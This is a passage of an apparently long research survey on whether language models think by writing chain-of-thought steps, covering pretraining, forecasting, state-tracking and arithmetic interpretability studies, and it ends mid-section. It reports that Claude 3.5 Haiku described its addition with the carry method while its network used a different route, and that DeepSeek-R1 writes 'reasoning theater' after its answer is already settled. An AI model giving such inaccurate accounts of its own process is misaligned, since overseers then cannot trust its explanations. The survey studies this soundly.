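Test scores can rise because a model has learned to write out its steps. If the missing thoughts also help it learn how people write, they should lower its loss on ordinary text without thoughts in it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement on general web pages, but notes that Ruan and colleagues saw none on pages about mathematics.

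Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, repeating the text as often as was useful. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, expand the documents. In one version, it rewrote each document 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia. In another, the researchers stitched the rewrites into one "megadoc". In a third, Llama inserted 32 rationales into each document, each explaining how the next part followed from what came before. The researchers estimated that, to reach the same loss without these additions, a model would need 1.48 times as much real text to match separate rewrites, 1.64 times to match stitched rewrites and 1.80 times to match rationales.

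The rationales helped most, but rewriting documents, which adds no reasoning, still produced well over half the gain. The part that might be due to the reasoning is closer to the difference between 1.64 and 1.80. Even that might come from Llama's own knowledge, which Kim and colleagues worry about more for rationales than for rewrites. But all three methods helped more when the student model was five times larger, and we would expect a better student to gain less if it were only copying a stronger teacher. The results also come from a setting where text is scarce, so they don't show that a model with trillions of tokens of fresh text would gain as much.

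### Thinking before each token

Another way to find what plain prediction misses is to let a model think before it predicts. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a model the beginning of a text and have it write a chain of thought, then guess what comes next. The model makes eight attempts and gets a reward of 1 for each guess that matches the real text and 0 for the rest. Training makes the rewarded chains of thought more likely. The model writes the chains of thought itself, so there is no stronger teacher at this stage.

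One experiment started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to solve problems with a chain of thought. The new training used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, but only the tokens that a small model had found hard to predict. On the hardest tokens in new solutions, the original model's most probable token was right 20.4% of the time without thinking. After the new training, the model was right 23.8% of the time with thinking.

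Before that training, the model did far worse when it thought first, scoring 1.4%. This may be partly because it didn't give its guesses in the right form, but guessing someone's next word is also a different task from solving their problem. In one example, the trained model has to continue a text on the length of vectors after the words "go over some". Its reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates and describes what usually follows the formulas in teaching materials. This is sensible reasoning about how people write textbooks, but it doesn't use any of the math of vectors.

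The gain of about 3 points is a rough measure of what this model missed when it predicted without thinking. It could be too high, because the model had just trained on solutions from the same collection, and Dong and colleagues do not report how well it would have predicted without thinking after the same training. It could also be too low, because a better reasoner might gain more from thinking. Even with thinking, the model got about three-quarters of the hardest tokens wrong. Many of those tokens probably depended on the writer's choice of words, which mathematical reasoning could not determine.

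A small gain in prediction can still accompany a larger difference in reasoning. The starting model solved 51.2% of a separate set of problems. Reinforcement Pre-Training raised this to 56.3%, while further training on plain prediction of the same solutions cut it to 10.7%. Those solutions were finished work, without the long trial and error that the model had learned to write for itself, and training on them probably taught the model to omit that process.

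## Does a model think in order to predict each step, or think by writing the steps?

When a model writes "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" and then "42", it may have worked out 42 in a forward pass before writing anything, and included the carry only because people usually do. Or it may have got 42 by reading back the carry it wrote, as Ana does. Paul Christiano drew this distinction in April 2023, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict a person's words, or by predicting them. In the second case, the model has learned to copy steps that lead people to correct conclusions, and the steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

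Christiano also suggested a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, then predicts a person thinking step by step about the same question. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from imitating human steps. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A direct prediction can draw on tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

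### Forecasts with and without written reasoning

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, and in all of them written reasoning adds little or nothing. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The basic prompt asked only for a probability, while another told the model to approach the question step by step and explain its reasoning. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

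The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. Reasoning step by step improved the score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tried. It also increased the forecasts' average distance from 50% from 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking the model to play an expert forecaster improved the score by 0.001, and asking it to use Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030.

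Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, came closer to asking models to predict a person by having them write a script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the event. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 with the script (lower is better), and most of the other models also did worse with the script. However, the direct prompt told the models to consider what might move the forecast up or down, so both versions involved some reasoning. Lu also set the script on the day the outcome became known, so the characters could announce a result without working towards it.

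The cleanest comparison is by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used a 32-billion-parameter model from a family specially trained for forecasting, and gave it news articles with each question. To get a forecast without reasoning, they inserted an empty block where the model would have written its thoughts, so it had to answer at once. On 67% of the 302 test questions, this answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

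By Christiano's test, this model does most of its useful thinking about the news before it writes anything. But forecasting may be a poor task for measuring the benefits of reasoning. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the right answer usually wasn't among those it gave a high probability, so it probably lacked information that reasoning would not supply. Its developers had also trained it with rewards, so its reasoning is no longer simply a prediction of what a person would write.

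Results on other tasks are more mixed. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge climate scientists' confidence in various statements. The model's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning and fell to 35.7% with more. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and reports that reasoning raised its accuracy by 3.9 points in the logic section and by 0.2 points in reading comprehension. Logic questions more often require several steps that depend on each other, and writing helps with those for a mathematical reason.

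### Five cards and n shuffles

Suppose five cards lie in the order A B C D E, and a page lists shuffles to apply to them.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| reverse the last three cards | E B D C A |

If a model writes down the order after each shuffle, each step is easy. To write the next card, it finds the current shuffle and copies the card from the right place in the previous line. If each card is one token, 1,000 shuffles take 5,000 forward passes, and no pass handles more than one shuffle. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that information in a forward pass only moves up through the layers, but a written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can build on it.

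If the model has to give the final order straight away, it must deal with all the shuffles in a single pass before it can output even the first card. A network with 100 layers that applied one shuffle per layer could handle only 100 shuffles. It can handle more by combining shuffles before applying them. With five cards, swapping the first two and then moving the last to the front has the same effect as one shuffle that takes the cards from positions 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4. A network can combine all the shuffles in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,000 take ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each doubling of the list adds only one round, but the number of layers is fixed, so some lists will still be too long.

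Trained networks do learn this method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track shuffled objects, then used probes and interventions to study how the models did it. The models combined shuffles in groups, much as described above, and the researchers found no sign that any of them followed the order one shuffle at a time. Some models also counted to work out whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the original, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders. The choice of method sometimes made a large difference on long lists. So a model that answers at once can be right without going through the shuffles one at a time, as a person with a pencil would and as a model does when it writes out each order.

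The steps people write down can also teach a network a calculation that it could not have learned from the answers alone. Suppose a page lists 1,000 shuffles and gives only the final order. The shuffles determine that order, so its entropy is zero, but a network with too few layers can only guess among the 120 possible orders, at a loss of log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If the writer recorded every intermediate order, the same network could bring its loss on every line close to zero.

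*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) points out that the problem of tracking shuffled cards is also central to following chess moves, running computer code and keeping track of the characters in a story.

### What transformers can compute with written steps

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. Earlier work had shown that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, components that can count, and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The five-card problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, where the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when a network combines shuffles in pairs. Most complexity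 theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the five-card problem at every length in one pass.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems that need memory of about log n; no known problem where the steps help |
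| about n | anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the five cards |
| up to some power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

To prove the last two results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. They assumed an idealised form of attention and a slight change to one standard component. All the results assume that the network's internal numbers have limited precision, with a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the length. They also concern what some choice of parameters can do on inputs of any length, not whether training will find those parameters.

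Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They replaced each number with its remainder after division by a prime, so that it fits in one token. With the prime 11, 2 × (3 + 4) = 2 × 7 = 3, because 14 leaves a remainder of 3. Under the same conjecture and limit on precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve all such problems without writing intermediate steps unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length. But a transformer of fixed size can write out correct solutions line by line, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations.

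A forward pass can do many calculations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the result of the last. Feng and colleagues say that writing out the solution increases the network's "effective depth", because each line is fed back in as input. They also trained networks on these tasks and two others. Networks trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions consistently solved the problems, including some longer than any in training. This is good evidence that a network can think by writing human-style steps, at least when the training solutions all follow one correct format.

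### Erasing the steps

If a model thinks by writing, it should lose the answer when someone erases what it wrote. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the five-object problem, using only shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible orders and a 1.7% chance of guessing correctly. Small four-layer networks that wrote the order after every shuffle got every list right, up to 128 shuffles. Replacing the written orders with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the rate for guessing. Networks trained to work without writing could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

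He and colleagues then described the same problem in words, as rotations of an object, to models from the Qwen3 family. When it wrote out its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without written reasoning, no model solved more than 3%. The theoretical limit cannot explain this failure, because a two-layer network had managed eight shuffles in one pass. The Qwen3 models had enough layers to combine four rotations, but their training had not taught them to. Writing out the steps also doesn't guarantee success on long problems. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models read documents describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one.

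The steps matter for ordinary mathematics too. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024. Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without their reasoning, up to 33%, but the share of problems that depended on the reasoning stayed about the same.

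Erasing a finished chain of thought also removes any answer written in it, so part of the drop could occur because the model has no answer to copy. He et al. therefore tested the model with only the beginning of each chain. With the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. With three-quarters, the figures were 60% and 68%. On these problems, the model could rarely give the correct answer before writing it in its reasoning.

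### Reasoning Theater

The most detailed study of when written steps matter is by Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied two large open models that write long chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The questions were multiple-choice with four options. Some came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from successively longer beginnings of its reasoning, in three ways:

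- A probe read the answer from the model's internal activity. It could combine activity from every token so far, giving more weight to some than to others.
- For a forced answer, the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that the writer was leaning towards. It had instructions not to solve the question itself, and to give no answer if the text did not yet show a preference.

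On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the reader could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers started much lower, and all three methods improved gradually together. Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. If the model reaches the answer by writing the reasoning, the probe and the reader should improve at about the same rate, so the difference between their rates should be near 0. If the model has the answer before it writes the reasoning, the probe's accuracy should start high and rise little while the reader's catches up.

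| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, which seems to write some unnecessary reasoning even on the hard questions. The probe probably did not work out the answers itself, because a probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to chance, while the real one scored 88%. Probe training used only MMLU, so some of the probes' weakness on GPQA could come from the change of questions. But forced answers need no training and show the same pattern. They are also more direct evidence that the rest of the text was unnecessary, since the model gives the same answer without it.

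Models also differ in how much they need written steps to answer a question. Probes applied throughout the reasoning on MMLU questions predicted the final answer with an average accuracy of 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a related 32-billion-parameter model, and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because the larger models can answer more of the questions without written steps.

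Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which may reflect real changes of mind or only imitate how people write. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's answer throughout. The model changed course in 2.0% of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments mostly reflect genuine uncertainty. The difference supports their conclusion, but the model still sometimes wrote as if it had doubts when the probe detected none. The phrases also did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

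Stopping a model early is a practical way to measure how much of its text was unnecessary. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half of the tokens and again kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on questions where the reasoning mattered, much of the text came after the answer had mostly settled.

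A single model can therefore reason through its text on one question and only appear to do so on another, even within the same test. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the model wrote its first word. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that fits the older Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

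In Christiano's terms, the model thought about "New World Order" before predicting the words, but thought about Python at least partly by writing the words. The two chains of thought read much alike, because people also write "let me recall" whether or not they already know the answer. Similarly, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when models decided whether to refuse a harmful request, the first fifth of the reasoning almost always determined the outcome. Developers had also trained these models with rewards, which can change how much a model relies on a written step such as a carry.

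## Which procedures do pretrained models use for arithmetic?

A model that must give a sum immediately can't write down the carries, so it has to do the addition within one forward pass. Arithmetic is the clearest test of which procedure a model has learned, because schoolbooks explain the usual human method repeatedly and every sum has one right answer. Most of the models in the studies below are base models, which have only been pretrained.

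### Looking for the carry

The most direct test is the carry swap described at the start, which should change the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32 if the model carries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying the internals of neural networks, includes this test.

The researchers searched several layers and positions in two models, using only sums that the models got right. The best method for Llama-3.1 8B adjusts which directions in the activity it copies until the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. The model gave the predicted answer in only 65% of swaps at the best layer. In Gemma-2 2B, no method got above 44%, which the researchers describe as chance level. The same method found other quantities more easily. For example, on school science questions with four options, swaps of the right option's position had the predicted effect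 84% of the time in Llama.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry, or may store it in a form that these methods, which mostly look for straight directions in the activity, cannot isolate. The failure of several methods is some evidence against Ana's procedure, but finding out what the models do instead would be more convincing.

### Rules for ranges and remainders

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tested four base models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The problems, such as 226 − 68, covered all four basic operations and used numbers small enough to be single tokens. The researchers copied activity from one problem to another to find which parts of the network affected the answer. In the smaller Llama, a few attention components bring the two numbers and the operation to the "="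 sign, and the later layers compute the result. When the researchers set every other part to its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance.

They then looked at single neurons, the units in the part of each layer that transforms one position at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance. Many of these neurons followed a recognisable rule. One was highly active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to a particular remainder, or to one of the two inputs falling within some range.

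Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 130 to 165, and a third boosts results that end in 8. (Only the first range is from the study.) The only result all three boost is 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". A computer program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such rules, counting a match when neuron and rule overlapped by more than 60%.

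To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off neurons in two ways:

- They removed all the neurons for one rule. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from a starting level of 95%. It fell less on other problems.
- They took one problem at a time, worked out from its numbers which rules should apply, and removed neurons that followed those rules. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons that followed other rules.

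The second test is stronger because the researchers could predict which neurons a problem depended on from its numbers alone. It is good evidence for learning the reasoning in sense (b), in which internal quantities match steps, although the steps are not Ana's or Ben's. But the researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and a larger structure could still organise them.

In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, the incorrect answers had more neurons whose rules applied, but those neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support.

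Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia saved at different points in training. The rules already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do it well, and the final set of rules built up gradually from there. The researchers found no sign that the model had used another method first, or that a tidier method was replacing the rules by the end of training.

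### Numbers on dials

The rules about remainders may come from the way models represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Researchers found that a model's internal activity for a number combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with several circles. Each circle works like a dial. On a dial with a period of 10, adding 1 turns the dial 36 degrees, so 7, 17 and 27 all point the same way. The main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so they call the combined shape a generalised helix.

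To add two numbers on a dial, one adds their angles. For 17 + 25, this gives:

| Period of dial | Angle for 17 | Angle for 25 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, same as 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, same as 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 42 |

This method never carries a digit. On the dial for last digits, 7 + 5 goes past the top and stops at 2, and the method doesn't use the fact that it went past the top. The largest dial already gives 42, but its numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 42 into 41 or 43. The smaller dials can correct such errors because their numbers are much further apart.

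To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activity at that number with the point on the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 when they copied all of the activity from a run with the right number. A smooth curve with the same number of adjustable terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result depends on fitting the helix to the numbers in their correct order.

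They also followed the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. What they could not isolate is the central step, how the network gets from two helices to one. They suspect that it uses an identity from school trigonometry,

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

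which gives the position of the combined angle from the positions of the two separate ones. Earlier researchers had proposed the same method for small networks trained only on arithmetic, and had not been able to isolate this step either.

This comes close to sense (c), a procedure whose intermediate quantities cause the answer, but falls short because of the missing step. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be one of several methods.

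Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia, so the two accounts have to fit the same networks, and they probably can. A neuron that reads the helix's component with a period of 10 will respond to particular last digits, and one that reads the component with a period of 100 will respond to a range. Nikankin and colleagues regard such components as only part of a more complex mechanism, which also has to handle multiplication and division. The helix does seem less complete for those operations. On whole-number division and on multiplying by 1.5, it carried less of the relevant information than a general summary of the network's activity with the same number of dimensions.

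Llama 3.1 8B also uses its dials for questions that don't look like sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested it on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle of 12 and could have found the answer by moving halfway round. To add, it uses dials with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for ordinary sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, take part in this step for every kind of question tested.

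Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, adds that changing the dials for the sum changes the month the model names. The researchers had to enlarge the dials to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". Still, the model uses the same 28 neurons for months, days and plain numbers, which would be surprising if it had learned a separate trick for each kind of question.

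### Units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that base models do something similar to a person adding column by column on paper. They gave the models 1,000 three-digit sums and looked for neurons whose activity depended mainly on one column. For example, a neuron might respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units. They found one group of neurons for the units, one for the tens and one for the hundreds, with little overlap.

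They tested the groups by swapping them between sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so putting the units group from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit, giving 573. Llama 3 8B switched to exactly the predicted answer in 51% of 200 such swaps for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Failed swaps rarely changed a digit in the wrong column.

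The success rates were much lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so the groups only partly explain how the larger model adds. The groups are also large, with about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the smaller Llama belonging to one of them, while Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5%.

None of those sums involved a carry. Carrying turns three separate additions into one procedure, so the researchers tested it separately. They kept 347 + 231 as the first sum and took the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer would become 582 if this group also passed on the carry, or 572 if it supplied only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The tens group gave the same result, favouring 528 over 628.

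Baeumel and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carries. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a network with dials, which gets the higher digits from a separate reading of both numbers and doesn't need to pass anything from the units to the tens. The experiments do rule out a version of Ana's method in which the neurons that add the units also carry the 1 to the tens column.

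The order of digits in written text makes carrying awkward. Ana works out the units first, but the text a model is trained on gives her answer from left to right, with the units last. This isn't a problem for Llama, which produces a three-digit answer as a single token. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so it has to account for any carry into the hundreds before it has written the tens or the units. In 347 + 253 = 600, the tens digits add up to only 9, so the first digit is 6 instead of 5 only because of the carry from the units.

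### 36 + 59

In the best-known case, researchers compared how a model added with its own explanation of how it did so. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement for part of its network, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and those inputs often have something obvious in common, so a person can label the feature. They then traced which features increased the activity of which others as the model computed 36 + 59.

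They found two main paths running side by side:

- The rough path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum of about 92.
- The precise path ignores size. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrives at a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so Claude can get the right answer without carrying. The rough path is a little like Ben's rounding, but Ben subtracts what he added, while Claude uses the last digit to correct the estimate.

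The researchers then asked the model for the sum in a conversation, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how the model produced this 95 and found the same features as before. The explanation gives a valid way to add 36 and 59, but it does not describe what they found in the network.

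Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the model learns to explain sums by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do them "in its head" without such hints.

This bears on the argument that predicting human reasoning requires acquiring it. Some training texts explain Ana's method, but many more contain only her results. A model can lower its loss on the explanations by learning to write "carried the 1" in the right place and memorising simple facts such as 6 + 9 = 15. It can lower its loss on the bare results with any method that fits into a forward pass, whether or not the explanations describe it. Claude seems to have learned to predict how people describe addition well, while using a different method to add.

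People show the same mismatch. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings gave a plausible account that left out what had influenced them.

The features involved are also useful outside written sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This swap is stronger evidence than the diagram for 36 + 59 alone, because it changes the real model's output as the explanation predicts. The example also suggests that a model trained on text might learn such a feature because a great deal of text contains additions that nobody wrote out.

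Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their examples as "existence proofs" from a biased sample. Their replacement model only approximates the original network, so it could miss a carry. Post-training may also have shaped both Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation and its arithmetic. The studies of base models make it likely that pretraining alone can teach a model to add without an obvious carry, but they did not include asking those models to explain their answers. Nobody knows whether the written explanations helped the model learn to add. Testing this would require comparing a model trained with the explanations to one trained without them.

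### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

Addition by dials or by two paths can be exact. A study from June 2026 looks at a task on which models seem to use rules that can't be. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models, five of them base models, questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The schoolbook procedure is to convert both to the same unit and compare. In logarithms to base 10, the difference is

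log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. The result is negative, so the second length is larger. The further it is from zero, the bigger the difference between the lengths.

The models did well when the two quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. A model that converted imprecisely would also fail on close comparisons, so this pattern alone doesn't show which method the models used. The researchers therefore fitted simple formulas, each based on a different idea of what a model was computing, to predict how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. The table shows how well some of these formulas predicted the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base on new questions about metric lengths, measured by R². A comparison counts as close if the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

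| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| the true difference, as calculated above | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| each length converted to a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| exact difference between the numbers, and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| only which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| a broad set of shortcuts | 0.886 | 0.687 |

When two measurements are close, the correct rule explains almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, while two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explain about three-quarters of it. These facts can't determine the right answer. For example, 110 cm and 130 cm both have a larger number and a smaller unit than 1.2 m, but only 130 cm is longer.

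The researchers also looked for one part of the models' activity that held the difference between the numbers and another that held the difference between the units, and replaced each with its value from another question. The answers changed as predicted more often than when the researchers did the same with converted lengths or with the four original numbers and units.

This second result is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it may seem. A model could compare numbers with numbers and units with units and still be exact. For example, to compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, it could use the fact that 110 is about 92 times 1.2, while a metre is 100 times a centimetre. Because 92 is less than 100, 1.2 m is longer. The swaps support the view that the model compares numbers and units separately instead of converting, but they don't show how precisely it measures each difference; the evidence that it does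 so crudely comes from the table. Sasaki and colleagues also point out that they compared only the explanations they had thought of, and only for models that answered at once.

### Can many shortcuts make a procedure?

A procedure, as defined at the start, uses intermediate quantities to give the right answer for every input of a given kind. Claude's two paths could meet that definition. If the rough estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, the two paths together always give the right answer, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. Neither path is enough alone, and Ana likewise has to combine memorised sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12, with a rule for carrying.

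Baeumel and colleagues make a similar case about the bag of heuristics. They looked at the top 20 neurons per layer in each of their groups and found many of the same rules. For example, the hundreds group included a neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999, and the units group included one that responded to even results. These rules may be parts of a method that handles each digit, even though they look unrelated when seen one at a time. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it is small and relies on judging patterns by eye.

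Nikankin and colleagues disagree, arguing that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table, because each rule only adds some support to some numbers, and nothing ensures that the right number gets the most. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. That error rate alone doesn't show that it lacks a procedure, since Ana clearly has one and gets a tenth of her sums wrong. But Ana makes errors because she leaves out a step, and she would be right if she did them all, whereas no step is missing when a bag of heuristics gives the most support to the wrong number.

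Longer numbers are also a problem for the models' methods. Estimating a sum to within 4 is easy enough when the sum is near 95, but near 950,000 the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in 240,000. A network could add more dials or paths, but it would have to learn each one, while Ana only has to repeat the same steps in another column. These studies did not go beyond three-digit numbers, so they don't show how far the models' methods extend.

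The answer depends on the task. For two-digit sums, Llama 3.1 8B has something close to a procedure, since it is right 98% of the time and uses the same mechanism for arithmetic on months. For comparing lengths, the models seem to have only a collection of shortcuts, not a procedure, because the two crude facts they use often conflict and they seem to have no reliable way to decide between them. On sense (d), whether a model uses the writer's own procedure, every study of addition suggests that the models mostly learned to add by other methods, even though their training text was full of people carrying.

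## What do models learn when every step of the training text can be checked?

Nobody knows how many of the sums in Llama's training text included a written carry, or how many of those carries were right, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's method came from people's written working and how much developed independently. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating all the training text with a program. They then know the procedure behind every line, can check each step the trained model writes, and can introduce errors into the steps in the training text to measure the effect. Two such studies used the same school maths problems and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

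### Organs in a salt marsh

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced iGSM, a program that generates an endless supply of school maths problems with solutions. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a short example, which amounts to this:
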